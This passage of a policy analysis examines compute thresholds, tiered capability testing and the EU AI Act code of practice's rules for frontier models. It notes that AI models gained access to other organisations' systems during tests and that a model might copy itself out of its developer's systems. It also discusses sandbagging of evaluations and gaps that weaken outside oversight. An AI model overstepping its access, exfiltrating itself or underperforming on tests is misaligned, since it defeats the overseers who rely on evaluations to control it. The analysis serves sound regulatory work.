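The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly describes a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and says it needs a mechanism for updating it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes compute as an initial filter at best. It warns that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large, benign ones. The brief cites Heim and Koessler for its conclusion, so its support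 is not fully independent.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a compute threshold, developers would have to run thousands of expensive tests on models that foreseeably pose no risk, and that start-ups would be least able to afford them.

### Precedents in other fields

Heim and Koessler cite three other laws that use an easily measured number to decide who must examine a risk more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks. Under EU data protection law, organisations that process data "on a large scale" must assess the impact. Member states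 have set different thresholds for "large scale", mostly based on the number of people whose data is involved.

The contaminant rule is the least similar to a compute floor, since concentration is part of what makes a contaminant harmful, while compute is not directly harmful. The number of users is a closer parallel because, like compute, it is easy to measure and only indirectly related to harm. But a platform rarely becomes more influential as it loses users, whereas developers regularly make more capable models with less compute. A compute floor therefore needs regular revision, while lawmakers can probably keep the 45-million-user threshold unchanged for years.

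### The 200-model example with two tiers

In the example with 200 models, 27 are above the compute floor, so their developers have to notify the regulator and run tests. With the error rates used earlier, the tests flag about 6.6 of them, and only those are subject to the heavy duties.

| Outcome | Risky models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy duties | 5.6 | 0.95 |
| Light duties only | 2.4 | 18.05 |
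| No duties | 2 | 171 |

For the heavy duties, the scheme makes the same errors as a "both" rule, including 4.4 missed risky models. The light duties make some of those misses less serious, because the regulator knows that the 2.4 risky models with light duties exist and has their test results. It can order new tests if better methods appear or an incident raises doubts, but it knows nothing about the two risky models below the floor.

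By a rough calculation, the light tier is worthwhile if a miss is more than three times as bad as wrongly placing a harmless model under heavy duties. This assumes that light duties prevent a quarter of the harm from a risky model that passes its tests, and that they cost the developer of a harmless model a tenth as much as heavy duties. The benefit then equals avoiding 0.6 misses, and the cost equals about 1.8 wrongful inclusions under the heavy duties. In practice the threshold is lower, because a "both" rule requires testing the same 27 models anyway.

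The floor also saves regulators a lot of work. If checking a model thoroughly took four people two months, a team of 36, like the EU AI Office's evaluation unit, could check 54 models a year. It would finish the 27 models in six months but need nearly four years for all 200.

### What a lower floor costs and gains

Lowering the compute floor brings more of the risky models into testing, along with many more harmless ones. The table compares four floors. The high floor uses the error rates given earlier for a raised compute threshold, and the error rates for the low floor are assumptions.

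| Compute floor | Models tested | Risky, heavy duties | Risky, light duties only | Risky, no duties | Harmless, heavy duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.98) | 9.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Original (0.8, 0.9) | 27 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Low (0.9, 0.7) | 66 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.9 |
| None | 200 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 9.5 |

Lowering the compute floor from the high level to the original one takes about 12 extra tests for each extra risky model that ends up with heavy duties. Lowering it again to the low level takes 56 tests per extra risky model, and then removing it takes 191.

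Even with no floor, the tests miss three of the ten risky models. If better methods raised the capability test's sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.8, a regulator using the original floor would impose heavy duties on 6.4 risky models. That is slightly more than with the low floor and the weaker test, and it takes 39 fewer tests. A regulator with a limited budget may therefore gain more from improving its tests than from lowering the floor.

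Lowering the compute threshold also sharply increases the number of models it covers. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 did by the time of writing. The article argued that a threshold that low was unwarranted because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler described three possible compute floors. A floor of 10^26 FLOP or more would cover only models larger than any then in existence, which were the most likely to have surprising abilities. A floor of 10^25 would also cover the leading models of the time, and one of 10^24 would add a wide safety margin but cause many false alarms. They also suggested that regulators could leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future techniques that improve a model after its main training run.

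A tiered scheme can set a lower compute threshold than a law that attaches every duty to compute, because most models just above the threshold face only notice and testing requirements. Legislators can also set several thresholds. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a proposed US law, would have required registration and benchmark results above one threshold, and a safety plan and permit above a higher one. The higher threshold is harder to defend on Heim and Koessler's reasoning, because it attaches heavy duties to compute, which is a crude signal.

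### Stepwise benchmark testing

Capability tests can also come in stages. Hobbhahn and colleagues would run the benchmarks behind their proposed score in three steps, with cutoffs that are only illustrations:

1. Run MMLU-Pro, and stop if the model scores below 65%.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and stop if it scores below 40% on the first or 45% on the second.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the full score.

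A model that stops before the last step does not count as having high-impact capabilities. The steps are ordered mostly by the resources they need. Most developers already run MMLU-Pro, while the last step tests the model as an agent, which takes the most resources.

The savings are small for a large developer. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. At those limits, skipping five of the six benchmarks would save $5,000 and 15 days of work, while training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $10 million at 2024 prices. Early exits are more useful for small developers below the compute threshold, who may have to assess their own models.

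Each exit also adds another chance to miss a capable model. For example, a model could score 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 75% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval. Its score on the four-benchmark formula would be 1.98, twice the threshold of 0.99, but it would exit at the first step.

Suppose a highly capable model has an independent 5% chance of falling short on each of the three cutoffs and on the full score. The full score alone would miss 5% of such models, but the stepwise procedure would miss 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. The proposal could also be read to mean that a model stops at the second step only if both results are low, in which case the procedure would miss about 10%. Benchmark results are correlated, so the real increase is probably smaller under either reading.

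Early exits also make sandbagging easier. The earlier hypothetical model A scored 70% on MMLU-Pro and 1.37 overall. Its developer would have to lower the MMLU-Pro result by about 15 percentage points to bring the overall score below 0.99 through that test alone, but slightly more than five points would be enough to trigger the first exit. Regulators could reduce both problems by setting the cutoffs well below the results of any model that has scored 0.99 or higher overall, and by fully testing a sample of the models that exit early.

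A system can be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, also notes. General benchmarks are therefore a poor first step when the law targets a specific danger. If the law targets help with weapons, for example, the first step should be a cheap test of that ability.

### How AI companies decide when to test

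Developers also need a first filter, because they can't put every version of every model through weeks of expert testing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and controls on release. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited all three companies' policies as examples of using effective compute to choose when to test. Effective compute adjusts for better methods, so a new model has four times the effective compute of an older one if the older methods would have needed four times the older model's compute to match the new model's performance.

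Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, combined this measure with a time limit. The company would test a model comprehensively if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last comprehensively tested model, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. For the industry's largest models, the two conditions would have been met at about the same time. If training compute grows 4.6-fold and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute quadruples in a little over six months.

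If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would apply the stronger safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold. A law could use the same default. If results split between clear and unclear as assumed for the cancellable trigger, heavy duties would then apply to 7.6 of the eight risky models above the floor instead of 5.6, and to 7.6 harmless models instead of about one.

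Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that it doubled the original three-month time limit in October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late. It wanted to avoid rushed work, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic also found that it could not confidently establish the policy's safety margin, defined as a sixfold increase in scale. Legislators who write a similar margin into law could face the same problem.

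Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer uses a multiple of compute as a trigger. Instead, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

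Capability thresholds still determine which protections Anthropic plans. But the policy separates those plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address, regardless of the compute used. Every such model first goes through automated tests. An internal advisory group can then ask for slower work, such as probing by experts or laboratory studies. A "High" result requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one requires them during development as well. In a separate document on legal compliance published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

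Both companies now rely on judgement where a law would need a number. That can work inside a company, which knows all its models and can run cheap tests on each of them. A regulator lacks this knowledge, and a law that required testing only for "significantly more capable" models would let developers decide whether their own models needed it. A compute floor prevents this. Heim and Koessler similarly advise against using effective compute in regulation because there is no standard way to measure it and outsiders would need confidential information to check the result.

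### Cheap but capable models below the floor

A regulator that requires tests only above a compute floor learns little about the models below it, so a floor that is too high can go unnoticed for a long time. In the twelve-model comparison, a floor of 10^25 FLOP would leave four models untested, including three that scored above 145. *Beyond Training* accepts compute as a useful way to pick out models for scrutiny at the training stage, but not as a way to govern what happens afterwards.

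One remedy is to add another way for models to qualify for testing. Transformer suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering questions, or requiring tests for models that cost a certain amount or match the abilities of models above the compute floor. The article calls the last option "a bit of a fudge". A cost condition would do little to bring cheap models into testing, but a capability condition could help a lot.

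Suppose the 200-model law also required testing for any model with a high score on a public benchmark. If the benchmark picked out one of the two risky models below the floor and 5% of the 171 harmless ones, about 37 models would need testing instead of 27. On average, 6.3 risky models would then get heavy duties. The low floor in the earlier table achieves the same result but requires 66 tests.

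The benchmark route is also easier to justify than the performance criterion in early versions of California's SB 1047, which could subject developers to the bill's full duties unless they qualified for an exemption. In a tiered scheme, a model that qualifies through the benchmark faces only a test at first. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision for updated or distilled models that are unexpectedly capable. Neither the benchmark route nor OpenAI's provision would identify a specialised tool such as the toxic-molecule generator MegaSyn.

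Another common proposal is a floor that rises with the largest training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold should rise so that it affects only a few leading systems. Heim and Koessler also mention a self-adjusting floor like the one Erben and colleagues described for the EU. Either version would keep ordinary models out of testing, but it would worsen the problem of capable models trained with little compute. If the floor rises 4.6-fold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, the ratio between them grows about 14-fold a year.

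A rising compute floor still makes sense as an early warning. Transformer argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, so regulators can test those and raise the floor again if they find nothing. Once a test does find a dangerous ability, models trained with less compute are likely to acquire it later, so regulators should lower the floor for that ability. If efficiency triples each year, they would have about two years before the ability required only a tenth as much compute.

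They may have much less time than that. DeepSeek's V4-Flash outscored GPT-5 only 11 months after GPT-5's release, using about one twenty-sixth of the pre-training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a drop that large would take about three years. Even if later training and benchmarks that overstate V4-Flash's ability explain part of the difference, a yearly review could come too late. Heim and Koessler recommended that US officials reconsider the 2023 executive order's threshold at least every couple of months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU AI Act has no formula for adjusting its threshold automatically.

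## How the EU code of practice scales duties by test results

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. A model usually falls into this category because its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act doesn't specify how much of this work a particular model needs. A code of practice gives more detail, and its Safety and Security chapter makes several duties stricter or lighter depending on the model's test results.

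### Legal status and signatories

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, after independent experts spent nine months drafting it. Signing is optional, but the duties in the Act apply either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, probably with more paperwork and less legal certainty.

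*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had followed the code and still broken the law.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not include Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, which are four of the eight companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It also does not include Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

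The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The provisions that lighten duties would then matter more.

### Tests during development

Suppose a signatory plans to train a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. It notifies the Commission once it knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and then has four weeks to approve a safety framework covering the model. The framework must also be final at least two weeks before release, and the signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

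The framework sets out when the provider will test the model during development, the levels of risk, and the safeguards each level requires. For each risk with such levels, the provider must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest level any of them has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

Samwald and colleagues call the testing times "trigger points". A provider can define them by training compute, elapsed time, stage of development, who has access to the model, the tools it can use, or the compute it uses for each answer. In the example, the provider might test at 2.5 × 10^25, 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, each four times the one before, and again before it gives the model access to the web. The EU system can therefore use compute to schedule tests as well as to bring a model under the law.

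These tests can be light, such as automated benchmarks. If the results are worrying, the provider must test more widely or deeply, or carry out the full assessment early.

The code lets a provider choose how many testing points to set and how far apart to space them, but the provider has to justify its choice. A provider that tested only at the end of training could miss a dangerous ability for months while its own staff used the unfinished model. A rule that required a test after every fourfold increase in compute would be easier to check, but it would miss gains from better training methods.

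### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Before release, the provider must carry out a full assessment. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider must also look for other systemic risks the model could pose. For each risk, it writes scenarios, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

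The standards for these evaluations address several weaknesses of capability tests. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, using the tools that customers are expected to have, and must use methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging. They should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

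The provider then compares the results with its risk tiers. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, tiers for the four listed risks must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A provider can add other measures, such as the model's tendency to deceive people. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail.

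Suppose the provider places a model in its second biological tier if novices using it complete at least twice as many steps of a laboratory procedure as novices with only the internet. In a trial, the model's users complete 1.7 times as many. The provider has chosen a margin of 25%, so it multiplies 1.7 by 1.25 to get about 2.1 and places the model in the second tier instead of the first. The chapter requires a margin but doesn't specify its size.

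A provider can still release a model that reaches a higher tier. It adds the safeguards planned for that tier, such as filtering requests about pathogens or giving the full model only to vetted users, and then assesses the risk again. It can go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or, if the model is already on the market, withdraw or recall it as necessary.

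The provider must also protect the model's weights against outside attackers and insiders. Insider threats include a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. At a minimum, the security must be designed to stop an attack by a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Providers can phase in these protections as the model becomes more capable during development.

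The provider sets the tier, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model. The AI Office checks this work afterwards rather than approving the release in advance. By the time the model goes on the market, the office receives a report with the test results and the provider's reasons for finding the risk acceptable. If the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the provider supplies a shorter one without delay.

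### Relief for models similar to an earlier one

A provider can avoid some duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is separate for each risk. If the new model is better at coding than its predecessor but no better at biology, the provider could avoid those duties for biological weapons, but not for cyberattacks.

The reference model must meet three conditions:

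- It was on the market before 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with its risks found acceptable and the AI Office has its report.
- The provider knows enough about how it works, what it can do and what safeguards it has.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then not raise any materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities related to the risk. The provider must also not know of any other difference that could materially increase the risk. The provider makes the comparison itself and justifies it in its report to the AI Office.

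Without the allowance for error, almost no model would qualify. If a new model and an equally capable reference model took ten benchmarks with independent errors, the new model would score no higher than the reference on all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. But the chapter also tells providers to leave a wide safety margin for measurement error, which would mean scoring clearly below the reference model. It doesn't explain how to reconcile this margin with the allowance, so a provider that wants relief can emphasise the allowance.

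Providers may also disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. A version 2 that is slightly more capable than version 1 can therefore qualify for lighter duties by comparison with it. Once version 2 has been through its own assessment, it can serve as the reference for version 3. The code doesn't require outside evaluators to have tested any version after the first.

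If a company released eight versions a year and kept pace with the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, each version would score about 1.75 points higher than the last. That gain is smaller than the 90% interval for Kimi K2.5's score, which is two points wide. Each step could therefore be mistaken for measurement error, even though the eighth version would score 14 points above the starting model.

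Each version still needs an internal assessment, and the AI Office could notice the pattern by reading the reports in order. A simpler solution would be to compare every new version with the last one that outside evaluators tested. The total gain without outside testing could then never exceed one minor increase.

The date in the first condition creates another gap. In July 2025, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. All three were already on the market, so they can serve as references even if they never went through the code's full assessment. The gap matters less each year, since most new models now match or exceed Gemini 2.5 Pro's general ability.

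If a reference model loses its status, for instance after an incident reveals an unknown danger, the provider has six months to find another reference or take on all the duties for the newer model. In a long chain of reference models, one discovery could remove the basis for several models' reduced duties at once, and each model could keep its reduced duties for up to six months.

### Exceptions to outside evaluation

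Providers must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own staff. A model that is similarly safe or safer compared with a reference model for a given risk is exempt from outside evaluation for that risk. Outside testing would probably add little if the comparison is right, but if it is wrong, the provider has used its own inexpensive tests to avoid review by the people most likely to find the mistake.

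The other exception applies even to the most capable models. A provider can go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none qualified. It must then count their absence as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

For this exception, the provider compares candidates with the chapter's qualifications rather than comparing models. The qualifications include expertise in the particular risk, secure handling of information and a promise of confidentiality. Few people outside government have the expertise to test for help with nuclear or biological weapons, so the exception is most likely to apply to some of the most serious risks. A provider could also discourage applicants by issuing a narrow call or setting a short deadline.

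The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. A public list of approved evaluators would make it harder for a provider to falsely claim that it couldn't find a qualified one, because the AI Office could ask whether the provider had contacted the people on the list.

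After release, a provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. Providers of similarly safe models are exempt from this duty too. A model released because of a mistaken comparison would therefore also get less independent testing once it was in use.

### The security exemption

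A model is exempt from the code's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. There is little reason to guard such a model closely, because a thief could get a better one for free.

The provider again makes this comparison, and the chapter doesn't name a test for it. If providers used the Epoch Capabilities Index, Kimi K3's score of 157 would exempt every model that scored lower, including GPT-5 at 150. The chapter's definition of a model presumably requires the open model to have systemic risk itself. Kimi K3 probably qualifies on compute, but it is less clear whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, because its pre-training used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

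An overall score can mislead in two ways. Open models may score higher on public benchmarks than their real ability warrants. If Kimi K3's score were five points too high, a closed model that scored 154 would be exempt even though it was more capable. A closed model can also be weaker overall but stronger at one dangerous task, in which case a thief would gain a capability that no free model offers.

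The relief for similarly safe models addresses the second problem by requiring a comparison on every relevant benchmark, including tests related to the particular risk. The security exemption has no such requirement. Adding one would fit the exemption's purpose, because a stolen model gives attackers nothing new only if the open model is at least as good at the tasks that matter to them.

When any developer, even one that has not signed the code, publishes the weights of a leading model, every weaker model can also become exempt from the code's security measures on the same day. Mistaken exemptions are hard to correct because nobody can recover stolen weights. The Act still requires adequate cybersecurity, however, so a provider that relied on a doubtful comparison with a published model would risk enforcement.

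### Two models compared

The model in the example, trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, is at the frontier and has entered a new biological tier. Another signatory trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company already sells a model that has been through the full assessment, scores 150 and does at least as well as the new one on every relevant benchmark. The new model is also weaker than Kimi K3 at every dangerous task the company tested.

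| Duty | Frontier model | Lagging model |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Yes | Yes |
| Have a framework with tiers and testing points | Yes | Yes |
| Run light tests during development | Yes | Yes |
| Assess all systemic risks before release | Yes | Yes, but can reuse earlier work that still applies |
| Use outside evaluators before release | Yes, unless a proper search finds none | No |
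| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Yes | No |
| Add safeguards against misuse | Yes, those planned for the new tier | Yes, enough to keep the risk acceptable |
| Follow the code's security measures | Yes | No |
| Send the AI Office a report at release | Yes | Yes, with a justification of the comparisons |
| Update the report at least every six months | Yes, while it is among the provider's most capable models | No |
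| Publish a summary of the report | Yes, if needed to assess or reduce the risk | No |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |

Test results remove five of the twelve duties for the lagging model, which is less capable than one the company already sells. The company still has to assess the model and write a report. To avoid the remaining seven duties, it would have to convince the Commission that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class.

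Four of the five reductions depend on the company's earlier model. A start-up that trained an identical model as its first product would have no reference model of its own. It could use another company's only if it had all the information needed to assess that model in full. Downloading an open model's weights would probably not be enough, since a full assessment may also require training data and past test results. The start-up would qualify for the security exemption but would still need outside evaluators.

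The code would therefore place a heavier burden of outside evaluation on a newcomer than on an established provider with an identical model. It eases this burden by letting smaller companies ask the AI Office for help and write less detailed reports. The AI Office could go further by publishing a few reference models with their test scores, so that new providers could compare their own models with them.

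### The code in practice

The capability thresholds in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published frameworks fit the code's approach well. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July how its safety, security and transparency work relates to the code. Anthropic produces risk reports about as often as the code requires updates for a provider's most capable models.

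METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released an example framework for companies that don't have one. It draws mainly on the Safety and Security chapter and has sections on accepting risks, on similarly safe models and on when a company expects to reach higher tiers. Anyone can copy it, but some sections are placeholders that the company must complete.

Some frameworks include a more contentious "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a company advance its models further than it otherwise would if a competitor deploys a system that may be unsafe. The reasoning is that another dangerous model adds little risk when one is already available.

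Signatories discussed these marginal-risk clauses on 17 July 2026, at a meeting of a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The clauses are a substantial concession because the code lets a provider proceed only if it finds its model's risks acceptable, and they make that finding depend partly on how the least careful competitor behaves.

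The AI Office also explained at the meeting how data on real use can supplement pre-release tests. Such data could also improve providers' forecasts, because they must try to collect information after release that helps them estimate when they will reach higher tiers. A provider that predicted it would reach a tier in 2028 but reached it in 2026 would have good reason to widen its safety margins.

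Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September, a spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

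According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the first requests for information came in August and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They followed incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' systems during tests.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The code's exemptions remove duties in the same areas, so a provider that has relied on an exemption may now have to defend the comparison behind it. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

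The incidents have also raised doubts about whether the Act covers testing inside a company. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that its research exemption excludes such testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not enforce the code's testing points for a model its developer never released.

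The Act can also be read as applying before a model's release, because a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows a model will cross the compute threshold, often before training starts. That duty would make little sense if the Act applied only after release. The code also describes risk management as continuing throughout a model's life, including development. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so a court may have to decide which reading is correct.

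### Who should set the tiers

Critics can fairly object that providers define the tiers that determine their own safeguards. Suppose two companies get the same result in the novice trial, 1.7 times as many steps completed, and both add a 25% margin. If the first company's second tier begins at 1.5 and the other's at 2.5, only the first has to add safeguards. The models pose the same risk, but the company with the laxer tier has lower costs and can release its model sooner.

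The code limits this freedom somewhat. A provider has to explain how its tiers keep risks acceptable, and it must log every change to its framework with the reasons for it. The code also requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, but a provider can easily meet this requirement by setting a tier very high. It could also raise a tier just before a new model reached it, as long as it gave a plausible reason.

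The AI Office receives the frameworks without redactions, so it can compare them. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risks, so outsiders usually can't make the same comparison. The checking therefore falls mostly to the AI Office's small staff. The chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. Company employees could help by reporting weak tests. The chairs had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since launched one.

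The usual argument for letting providers set their own tiers is that a fixed public scale would soon be outdated. This is clearly true of test scores, since benchmarks can saturate within months and the code's regular review may come only every two years.

A definition of a level of danger stays useful much longer than the test used to measure it. The Commission could therefore define minimum tiers by what a model enables people to do, and let providers choose the tests and add stricter tiers of their own.

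Such a scale would still need a fixed point of comparison. If the control group in the novice trial could use the latest free models, its performance would improve every year, and a new model might appear to add nothing even though it helped as much as earlier models did. Minimum tiers would have to either specify what the control group can use or measure a model's help in absolute terms.

The AI Office could introduce minimum tiers for the code's four listed risks without a new law. It can issue guidance at any time and propose changes to the code, which signatories would then have to accept. A company could refuse to sign a stricter version or withdraw its signature, but it would still have to show that it met the Act's requirements. The AI Office could then compare that company's own tiers with the published minimum.
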